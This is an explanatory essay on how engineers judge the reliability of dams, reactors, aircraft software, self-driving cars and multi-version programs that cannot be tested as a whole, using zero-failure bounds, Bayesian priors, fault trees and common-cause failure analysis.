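# Judging complex engineering systems that cannot be tested as a whole

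## Why a complete test is often out of reach

Engineers usually find out whether a machine works by running it. They cannot fully test a large dam, a nuclear power station or a spacecraft meant to land on another planet before people rely on it, because such systems are too big, too dangerous, too long-lived or too dependent on their surroundings. Engineers and regulators still have to decide whether to build and operate these systems, and they do so by inference, using tests of parts, experiments on small copies, computer models, extrapolation and the record of early service. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, since no test can contain every request and situation that a widely used system will encounter.

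### The kinds of test

A *whole-system test*, also called an integrated test, is a test of the complete system at full size under the conditions in which it will be used. Nuclear engineers have a well-developed vocabulary for the tests used in its place.

A *component test* examines one part alone, such as a pump on a test bench. A *separate-effects test* isolates one phenomenon or one region of a nuclear plant, such as how emergency water cools overheated fuel rods. An *integral test* lets all the main parts interact, usually in a facility much smaller than a real plant. In its guide to the safety analysis of nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks for separate-effects tests at full scale where possible. It accepts that integral tests may use a reduced scale, substitute materials, or different boundary conditions (conditions at the system's edges, such as the temperature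 of incoming water).

The guide also lists tests on an actual plant, such as those run during commissioning. These come closest to a whole-system test, but they do not cover the conditions that matter most for safety. For example, commissioning crews do not break the main coolant pipe of a new power station to test its emergency cooling.

### What stands in the way

At least five obstacles can rule out a whole-system test, and a single project often meets several of them.

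- Only one copy will exist. Nobody builds a trial Aswan High Dam, the dam that Egypt finished on the Nile in 1970, in order to test the real one.
- The test would cause the disaster it studies. Melting the core of a power reactor on its own site would show whether the containment building holds, and if it did not hold, the neighbours would pay for the answer.
- The service life is too long. A bridge may have to stand for a hundred years, and so would the prototype, before its weaknesses had all come to light.
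- The harmful event is too rare. If analysts put the chance of a catastrophic accident at one in ten million per reactor per year, checking the figure directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.
- Nobody can reproduce the conditions. Mars has different gravity and a different atmosphere, so engineers cannot rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth.

More money would remove the first of these in many cases. It does nothing for the reactor's neighbours.

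### Weinberg's jet engine and dam

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that engineers are extrapolating to untried conditions unless they build a full-scale prototype and test it under the precise conditions of use. They do build prototypes of jet engines, and they fix the faults on those or on the first production models. But a full-scale prototype is out of the question for the Aswan Dam, a large bridge or a 1,000-megawatt breeder (a power-station-sized reactor that makes more fuel than it burns). Even if one were built, Weinberg added, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting on the next.

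*Epistemological Chicken* describes one example of full-scale testing, the bird tests that new jet engines must pass. Engineers run the engine at speed and fire a four-pound bird into it, or an eight-pound one if the engine is very large. They also fire in eight birds of a pound and a half in quick succession, and a volley of sixteen small ones. The engine must not catch fire or throw pieces of blade out through its housing, and the operator must be able to shut it down afterwards. A manufacturer can afford to wreck an engine this way. But people choose the test conditions, and real flocks don't come in these fixed numbers. A full-size test is *representative* only if its conditions match those of use in every respect that affects the result.

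Without a prototype, engineers rely on judgement, which Weinberg describes as mostly caution. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will creep (deform slowly under load) makes the part strong enough for the worst conditions he can imagine, as far as his budget allows. Engineers gather more data in large part to avoid costly overdesign.

Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. He applied it to the harm from very small doses of radiation and to rare accidents. A single safety problem can contain both scientific and trans-scientific questions. If every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed at the moment the turbine shut down, a catastrophe would follow unless some further measure prevented it. No competent person disputes this. Everyone who had studied whether all the rods could fail together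 thought it extremely improbable, but some experts called it incredible and others would not, and Weinberg thought science could do little to settle the disagreement.

Weinberg is inconsistent about whether science could ever resolve the uncertainty. He says that it could conceivably find the answer about reactor accidents, given enough time and money, but that the attempt would be impractical. Yet he also says that some uncertainty about advancing technologies in general can never be fully resolved "as a matter of principle". Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, made a related complaint in a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Brooks found Weinberg's concept useful but wanted to separate questions that the institutions of science inherently cannot answer from questions that they cannot answer yet because knowledge has not advanced far enough. He objected that Weinberg's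 examples mix the two.

If a question is unanswerable only for now, research is the sensible response and a regulator might reasonably wait for it, but waiting achieves nothing if the question can never be answered. Most obstacles to a whole-system test are partly temporary and partly permanent. No advance in knowledge will supply ten million reactor-years of operation, but an advance may make some of that experience unnecessary. Similarly, the better metallurgists understand how steel ages, the less they depend on watching a single bridge for a century.

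Views on what is untestable can also change. In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), Robock, Bunzl and colleagues held that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere, without carrying it out at full scale. *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011) used climate model simulations to argue that a smaller deployment could reveal the climate's response within a decade, though a weaker trial would have to last longer. This argument relies on a model to show that a test of such models is feasible, and ten years of partial deployment would be a considerable intervention. Still, the paper recast a test that had seemed impossible without full-scale use as one that was possible, but slow and somewhat risky.

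### Häfele on taking the problem apart

Weinberg left open how much the partial tests can establish. Wolf Häfele's *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) took up that question and reached a more pessimistic answer, although Häfele had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors and was writing in defence of nuclear power.

Häfele begins by distinguishing a law of nature from the particular facts needed to apply it. Newton's law covers every falling body, but to predict how a particular apple will fall, we must also measure where it is and how it is moving at a given moment. Physicists call such facts initial and boundary conditions. Häfele calls them contingent, in the philosophical sense that they happen to be so. He thought engineers understand the laws governing a device such as a control rod well enough. The difficulty is with contingent facts, such as a flaw in one weld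 or the wear on one valve, because engineers can always learn more of them but never all of them. They can therefore add safety devices until the calculated risk falls below any chosen number above zero, but they cannot reduce it to zero.

Engineers traditionally cope with contingent facts by trial and error. They build something, it breaks, and they build it better. Häfele rules this out for the ultimate safety of reactors because the consequences of an error would reach too far. He writes that every country, and eventually the globe, is too small for such an experiment.

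Reactor engineers investigate the parts of a plant separately, checking whether the pressure vessel will hold and whether the control rods and pumps will work. To draw conclusions about the whole plant from these results, they need what Häfele calls "a certain preconceived idea of the various interactions" among the parts. This is the weakest point of the procedure, because each component test leaves the interactions out and so cannot supply that idea. Two pumps may both pass on the test bench, but neither result will show that they draw their power through the same duct in the finished plant. Combining the parts also introduces contingent facts that were not true of any part alone.

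The natural remedy is to test bigger pieces, and Häfele agrees that engineers look for the largest units they can get. A large, realistic test is useful because it includes the contingent facts, but those facts are specific to one unit on one day. The more of them the test includes, the less its result applies to any other unit or day. At the limit, a truly large-scale test shows only that a given device worked at a particular time and place. Häfele suggests that one might call such tests "happenings". (He also calls them integral tests, a term he uses more broadly than the IAEA does, to include experiments on whole reactors.) He recalls the debate over Borax-type experiments, which deliberately caused power surges in small boiling water reactors, and the argument that almost nothing general could be learned from them.

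Theory and experiment normally correct each other until they agree. That process stops where neither trial and error nor a decisive test is available, a condition Häfele calls "hypotheticality". He thinks arguments about the last remaining risk stay inconclusive however long they continue.

### Whether measurement restores generality

Häfele's claim about large tests seems too strong because it treats the outcome of a test as a single fact, whether the device worked. He mentions that extensive instrumentation could justify so expensive an experiment, and remarks that the instruments would then be measuring contingent elements. He is right about that, but according to his own account of the apple, a prediction needs those elements in addition to the law.

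If the experimenters record the state of the plant before the test, and the temperatures, pressures and flows at many points during it, they can give the starting state to a computer model and compare the model's predictions with what happened. Engineers call this comparison *validation*. It tests the model's equations and its assumptions about how the parts interact, which are not specific to one plant on one day, so any general conclusion is about the model.

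A failed test also has implications for more plants than Häfele allows. If the parts interact in a way the designers had ruled out, their preconceived idea is wrong for every plant they designed with it.

There is some evidence that the method works. The *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (2024), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, covers the computer programs that predict how water and heat move through a reactor. Analysts applied these programs to experiments of different sizes, and it appeared that the accuracy of the predictions "may not depend upon the scale". If this holds up, it is the sort of generality that Häfele thought was lost, but the finding is still quite uncertain.

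The IAEA's guide is more cautious about relying on a single test, because a program can match one set of data closely and another poorly, and no scaled-down facility can represent every phenomenon that matters in a full-size plant. The guide therefore calls for comparisons with many tests from different facilities, and for a statement of which phenomena each scaled facility represents correctly and which it does not. On this view, one well-measured large test is valuable alongside the others but cannot replace them.

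Measurement also gets harder as the test gets bigger. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, an American guide to checking simulations of airflow, describes a series of increasingly complex experiments, from air passing over a flat plate to a complete engine inlet in a wind tunnel. For the flat plate, experimenters measure the initial and boundary conditions accurately. For the complete inlet, they collect less detail because they mainly want to know whether the system performs, and they may be quite unsure what the conditions were. Large test programmes also tend to have fixed schedules and tight budgets, which make careful measurement harder. The data are therefore often thinnest in the tests where, by Häfele's argument, they are needed most, though this is a practical problem that more money could ease.

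More instruments will not help with failures that nobody has imagined, because experimenters create the conditions they have thought of and measure what they expect to matter. In 1975 a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer (1994) point out in *Society as a laboratory* that the big American reactor safety study of 1974 had not considered burning cable insulation as a possible cause of a major accident. The fire suggested the hypothesis for later simulation tests, which allowed for a candle flame and found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

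### First use as the experiment

Krohn and Weyer generalize from cases like this one. A theory of reactor safety makes claims about accidents, but only accidents could fully test it, and its purpose is to prevent them. Part of the knowledge therefore has to come from operation, so the first years of use are an experiment, even if the developers do not call them that. They quote a study by East German experts, who similarly said that only many years of carefully collecting and evaluating experience in working plants would bring anyone near a reliable figure for the overall risk.

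This puts them at odds with Weinberg, who thought that science could not answer some questions and that the public therefore had a right to debate them. In their view, science does answer many such questions, but outside the laboratory and at other people's risk. Society tolerates mistakes in research, they argue, as long as the mistakes stay inside the laboratory. Experiments there must be reversible, possible to interrupt, or too small to matter outside. When a working power station is used to test the theory, that condition no longer holds, and the public bears the danger of scientific error. The public may not know this, because such projects are usually justified as applications of verified knowledge.

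"Experiment" may not be the right word for such systems. Experimenters normally stand outside their apparatus and can stop it. Nobody can call off a dam once a region depends on it, and a reactor's operators and regulators are part of what is being tested. For Krohn and Weyer, an experiment needs a theoretical design with hypotheses about what will happen, a situation arranged so that someone can vary conditions and observe effects, and an organised research process tied to scientific institutions. The Aswan High Dam fits these conditions poorly. By Krohn and Weyer's account, people at the time saw it as a complex piece of technology at best, and only later came to regard such dams as experiments with the environment, the climate and the movements of the earth's crust. Where no organised research exists, Krohn and Weyer prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes".

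The objection affects the label more than the transfer of risk, which happens either way. But the conditions do show that people learn nothing from use alone. Somebody has to state beforehand what they expect, watch for departures and act on what they find. Krohn and Weyer's history of dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product of making certain weedkillers, shows how this can fail. After workers in Hamburg developed a skin disease, the German manufacturer Boehringer changed its process to reduce the contamination, and in 1957 it wrote to other producers worldwide about the danger and the remedy. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Demand was strong, and production by the uncorrected process increased.

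## How much trouble-free running a reliability claim needs

A trouble-free record of early service becomes stronger evidence of reliability as it gets longer. A pump that has run for a year without trouble is very unlikely to be one that fails every week, but it may well be one that fails every two years. Statisticians can work out which failure rates a clean record rules out. The record has to be extremely long to show that a system will almost never fail.

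### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has a fixed but unknown probability p of failing on each trial. A trial might be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a question put to an AI model. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

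(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np), so np must be about ln 20, which is 3.0. Hence, with 95% confidence,

p < 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. One failure among the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

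The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, n trials with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Nobody can calculate that probability without some prior view of how likely different values of p are. The rule also assumes that the trials are representative, that the system doesn't change during them, and that someone notices every failure.

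Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems no more than once in a billion flight hours. Testers would need about 3 billion hours of trouble-free running to show this by testing alone. That is 342,000 years for one copy of the system running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand copies.

Such a test would also reject most systems that should pass. A system that exactly met the target of one failure per billion hours would have only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without failing. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the target.

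The same arithmetic applies to the test that Weinberg imagined, in which 1,000 reactors run for 10,000 years to check an accident rate of one in ten million per reactor-year. At that rate, the test would produce one accident on average, with a 37% chance of none. Even a test with no accidents would only put an upper bound of about three in ten million on the rate. Lowering that bound to one in ten million would take an accident-free run three times as long.

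### What reactor experience could support

Real operating records are much shorter. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an estimate the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered in the 1960s, when there was little operating data. The contractor could conclude only that major accidents would happen at most once per 500 reactor-years, or twice a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the probability at one in a hundred million or far lower. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 200,000, and the operating record was too short to show which was closer to the truth.

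Weinberg applied the bound to actual experience in a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors (the most common type, cooled by ordinary water) had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without melting a core. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a run would have been only 22%. He calculated that if 500 such reactors got to the year 2000 without a melt, one could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 3,000 reactor-years.

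This count starts just after an accident, which makes the record look better. Three Mile Island happened after only about 700 light-water reactor-years. If we include those years and that accident, the record becomes one melt in 2,200 reactor-years, and the 95% bound rises to about one in 460. Starting afresh could be justified if the industry changed its plants and training enough after the accident, but we would have to judge that from something other than these statistics.

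Failures at neighbouring reactors are also not always independent. In 2011 one tsunami led to the melting of three cores at Fukushima in Japan. Because those reactors shared a coastline and a vulnerable power supply, they cannot be counted as three separate trials of what a large wave will do.

### Why testing cannot prove very reliable software

This arithmetic also applies to software, even though software doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the start. The same input in the same internal state always gives the same answer, but the inputs themselves are unpredictable. A faulty program therefore fails at unpredictable moments, and testers can treat its failures as random.

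Butler and Finelli of NASA used this model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to ask whether tests could prove software fit to control an aircraft or a reactor. Their example is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

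Developers also repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the history of repairs to predict how reliable a program has become. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an earlier experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a fault only after they find it, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

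Another strategy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to show. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

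More reliable versions might do better, but no feasible test could confirm it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. The testers might then believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

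Butler and Finelli conclude that we must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. The software may still be reliable, and a mathematical proof that it meets its specification may be excellent evidence of that. But in their view, experiments cannot establish whether proof or voting works better at the extreme reliabilities that matter.

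### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar products have behaved. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They begin with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raise the probabilities of the rates that best fit the results.

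Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, examined this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If the prior expresses almost complete ignorance and treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. For even odds of a billion clean hours, testers must first observe a billion. The 95% bound from this prior is again 3/t, so Bayesian reasoning saves no testing time for someone who starts with no knowledge of the system's reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

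A more favourable prior needs evidence behind it. If an earlier model ran for 100 million hours without failure, and the new model were the same in every relevant respect, engineers could add those hours to the new model's record. Usually the designs are only partly alike, and engineers have to judge how much of the old record to count. Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that we can know how reliable jetliners are in a way that we cannot for reactors. This is largely because jetliners change gradually from one model to the next and fly in great numbers, so each new design starts with a long and relevant record.

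When the target is very strict, a small difference in the prior can decide whether a system is approved. Suppose two engineers think a flight program is almost certainly faultless, but that it might contain a fault that would cause a failure every 100,000 hours on average. One puts the chance of this fault at 0.1% and the other at 0.01%. The program then runs for 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, without failing. A program with the fault would pass this test about 90% of the time, so the result barely changes either engineer's estimate. The first now expects about nine failures per billion hours, which is over the aviation target. The second expects about 0.9 and can approve the program.

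Prior knowledge shortens the test in this example. The first engineer would expect the program to meet the target after about 230,000 hours without a failure, or 26 years of running one copy, instead of 342,000 years. But the shorter test depends on the assumption that the program either is faultless or fails at that one rate, and the test does little to check this assumption.

### Software that acts only on demand

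Testing works much better for some kinds of software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A reactor protection system is a good candidate. It monitors readings such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. Engineers therefore want to know its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an event that requires a shutdown.

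Such a system gets few demands, so testers can simulate many years' worth quickly. Butler and Finelli acknowledged this advantage, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second and keeping the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day would need 1.3 years. They set systems with such infrequent inputs aside because flight control, their main concern, can't work with so few.

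British engineers have used the method on the protection system at Sizewell B, a working nuclear power station. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that testers gave the final version 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, the level that the British nuclear regulator recommends. The bound requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, so 5,000 were enough. One in a thousand is modest beside the aviation figure, but if the reactor needed the system once a year, it would mean one missed shutdown in a thousand years on average.

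IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lists five assumptions behind this kind of reliability claim. Two are easy to check. The testers must run more than 100 tests, and none may fail. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and start again from zero, because the corrected program is a different program.

The remaining assumptions need more care:

- The simulated demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones. Engineers have to identify the events that could require a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, estimate how often each happens, and work out how the readings would change. If they overlook a kind of accident, the tests leave it out too, however many they run.
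- The tests must be independent. Operators normally reset a protection system after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state. The time since the last reset must also make no difference to its response. If a fault built up slowly in memory over months of waiting, a rapid series of tests would miss it.
- The testers must recognise every failure. That is relatively easy here, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. It is much harder for software whose correct output is open to dispute.

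At Sizewell B, the testers had the hardware for only one component of the protection system, so a reliability figure for the whole system also depends on how one combines results from several components.

### The miles a self-driving car needs

Self-driving cars lack most of these advantages, since they act continuously and no list of demands covers what they meet on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used American human drivers as the standard. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven.

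| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it matches that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

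The top row is the zero-failure bound. The other rows allow for failures, and the bottom row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015.

The bottom row depends heavily on how much safer the car is. If the car cut deaths by only 5%, proving it was safer would take 215 billion miles. A large improvement would take far fewer miles to prove. In Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is true for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries. If a car caused 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, and each injury is treated as a separate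 event, 10 million miles would give about a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The cars have now driven far enough to test this. Waymo, the ride-hailing company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, they imply about three against an expected 58, a reduction of 95%.

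The company makes the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, publishes the underlying data, and follows methods from peer-reviewed papers. It adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without this correction, its cars would still have roughly 74% fewer injury crashes. The record therefore strongly supports the claim that the cars have injured people less often than average human drivers on the ordinary streets of these cities.

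Waymo's record does not yet support the same claim about deaths. Waymo gives no separate count of fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a significant comparison. The three or so serious crashes include any fatal ones that police reports have confirmed. Even if none were fatal, the zero-failure bound would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate of 1.09 deaths. With one fatal crash, it would be about 1.7. The national rate is also a rough standard for city driving, since it includes freeways and country roads. The small number of serious injuries is encouraging, but drawing a conclusion about deaths from it requires assuming that the cars prevent fatal crashes about as well as they prevent serious ones.

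The results also do not extend to every road, because the comparison leaves out freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' reliance on urban roads mapped in advance.

The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. That is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but the zero-failure bound assumes that the system stays the same. A serious fault in a new version would affect every car that received it, and miles driven with earlier versions are weak evidence that the new one is safe.

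## Calculating a system's reliability from tests of its parts

Engineers can test parts more cheaply and far more often than whole systems. To calculate the system's reliability from the results, they need a model of how failures of parts combine to make the system fail. The simplest models assume that parts fail independently, and most errors in the calculated reliability come from this assumption.

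### How failures of parts combine

Parts are in *series* if the system needs all of them. If they fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, so ten parts that each work 99% of the time make a system that works about 90% of the time. Parts are *redundant* if the system needs only one of them. The system then fails only if they all fail, and if they fail independently, the probability of that is the product of their failure probabilities. Two such pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000.

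Most real systems mix the two arrangements, and engineers use a *fault tree* to keep track of them. They start with the failure they want to avoid and work backwards to the part failures that could cause it. Branches meet at an OR gate if any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and at an AND gate if all of them must occur.

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, which share one power supply and send water through one valve. Any of three events would stop the water:

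- The valve sticks, which happens once in 10,000 demands.
- The power supply fails, which happens twice in 10,000.
- Both pumps fail. Each fails once in 100 demands, so the AND gate gives one in 10,000.

The three events feed into an OR gate, where small probabilities can be added, so the system fails about four times in 10,000 demands. An analyst who wrongly drew a separate power supply for each pump would calculate only about two in 10,000, because both supplies would then have to fail.

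An *event tree* starts with a mishap and traces what could follow. If a main pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the cooling then fails in four of every 10,000 breaks, the core melts once in 2.5 million years. If the containment building fails in one melt out of ten, a large release of radioactivity happens once in 25 million years. A *probabilistic risk assessment* adds up the frequencies of such sequences for every mishap on the analysts' list.

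### Ten parts that each pass 300 tests

Suppose ten parts are in series, and each passes 300 tests without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, testers can say with 95% confidence that each part fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying ten reliabilities of 99% gives only about 90% for the system, even though the parts passed all 3,000 tests.

The figure is so low because it is calculated as if every part were as unreliable as its bound allows. A part that really failed 1% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all its tests. The chance that ten such parts would all pass is about one in ten trillion.

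It is better to treat the 3,000 results together. Take the first test of each part and group these ten results. The system works only if all ten parts work, so the group is equivalent to one trial of the system. The second tests make a second trial, and so on up to 300. In symbols, if the parts have reliabilities r₁ to r₁₀ and the system has reliability R, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is

r₁^300 × r₂^300 × … × r₁₀^300 = R^300.

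Setting this equal to 0.05 gives R = 0.99. The testers can therefore claim 99% reliability with 95% confidence, just as they could if the complete system had passed 300 tests.

This claim holds only if the parts fail independently and behave in the system as they did on the bench. A bench test of one part leaves out the heat from neighbouring parts, and it cannot show that two parts use different units for the data they exchange. Faults of this kind have ended space missions. All 3,000 tests of the parts could succeed even if a bad connection made the complete system fail one time in ten.

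The people who run a system also interact with its parts. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel criticize the traditional engineering practice of treating a complex system as validated once its components prove acceptable. In a very reliable nuclear plant, for example, operators may at first blame a genuine alarm on a badly calibrated instrument. O'Hara and Wachtel want real crews to face accidents in a realistic simulator, including some in which several things fail at once.

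### Two pumps with a shared weakness

Suppose two redundant pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. But a single cause can disable both pumps, such as a flood, a bad batch of bearings, or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

If 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail for that reason once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times in a million. Separate failures that coincide add about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, about 50 times the rate expected if the pumps failed independently.

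A third identical pump would barely help. If their failures were independent, all three pumps would fail together once in a billion demands, but if the shared cause disables all three, the real figure stays near one in 20,000. Putting the pumps in different rooms or buying them from different makers would help more.

The share of common-cause failures is also hard to measure. Tests of each pump alone give no information about it. To show that the pair fails together less than once in a million demands, testers would have to run both pumps through about three million demands without a joint failure.

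### Programs written by different people

Two copies of a program share any mistake in it, although a physical hazard such as a flood can't damage the software itself. Voting among separately written versions avoids this problem only if different programmers make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 entry tests, each version ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared its output with that of a trusted 28th program.

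Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions failed independently.

The joint failures involved both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,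 so that different people make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said the students in it had worked too casually, 200 entry tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow varied solutions. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which testers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them. Only one pair of these faults was identical.

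In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent, because faults that look unrelated can make two programs fail on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their best answer was a replication in which a NASA-led group, including one of the critics, analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson accepted that all these experiments had used students, and that professionals might produce different results.

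Voting among versions still reduced failures. The average version failed seven times in 10,000 inputs, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed about four times in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently, the group rate calculated from their individual failure counts would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

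AI has now made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Versions written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of them computed the wrong circle around three points.

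Grouping the versions in threes and taking a majority vote reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Without that version, single versions would have averaged about 173 failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement that would be possible if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

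### Adding tests of the whole system

Even a few tests of the complete system can help check the model that connects the parts. *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2022) describes a way to combine these results with those from tests of the parts. The method finds the part reliabilities that make all the results most probable, under an assumed model that determines the system's reliability from those of its parts, such as the product rule for a series.

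For example, suppose two parts in series each pass 99 of 100 tests, so the model predicts a system reliability of 98%. The complete system then passes 18 of 20 tests, or 90%. The combined estimate is 96.7%, which is closer to the prediction because the parts were tested many more times than the system.

But the analyst shouldn't accept the combined figure too quickly. If the system worked 98% of the time, two or more failures in 20 tests would happen only about 6% of the time. The model may have left out a subsystem, or it may treat two parts as independent when one affects the other. Such an error carries over fully into an estimate based only on part tests, but doesn't affect one based only on system tests. Because nobody knows the size of the error before testing, Maranzano and Spall suggest assuming a plausible worst case and choosing the mix of tests that does best against it.

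Evidence about large systems is often much patchier than this. The National Academies' *Prerequisites for Combining Information*, part of a study of how the US Army tested its Stryker armoured vehicle, considers systems in which some parts have test results, others have only simulations or old records, and some have no data. It recommends first drawing a fault tree or similar diagram so that everyone can see which evidence applies to each part and which parts have none.

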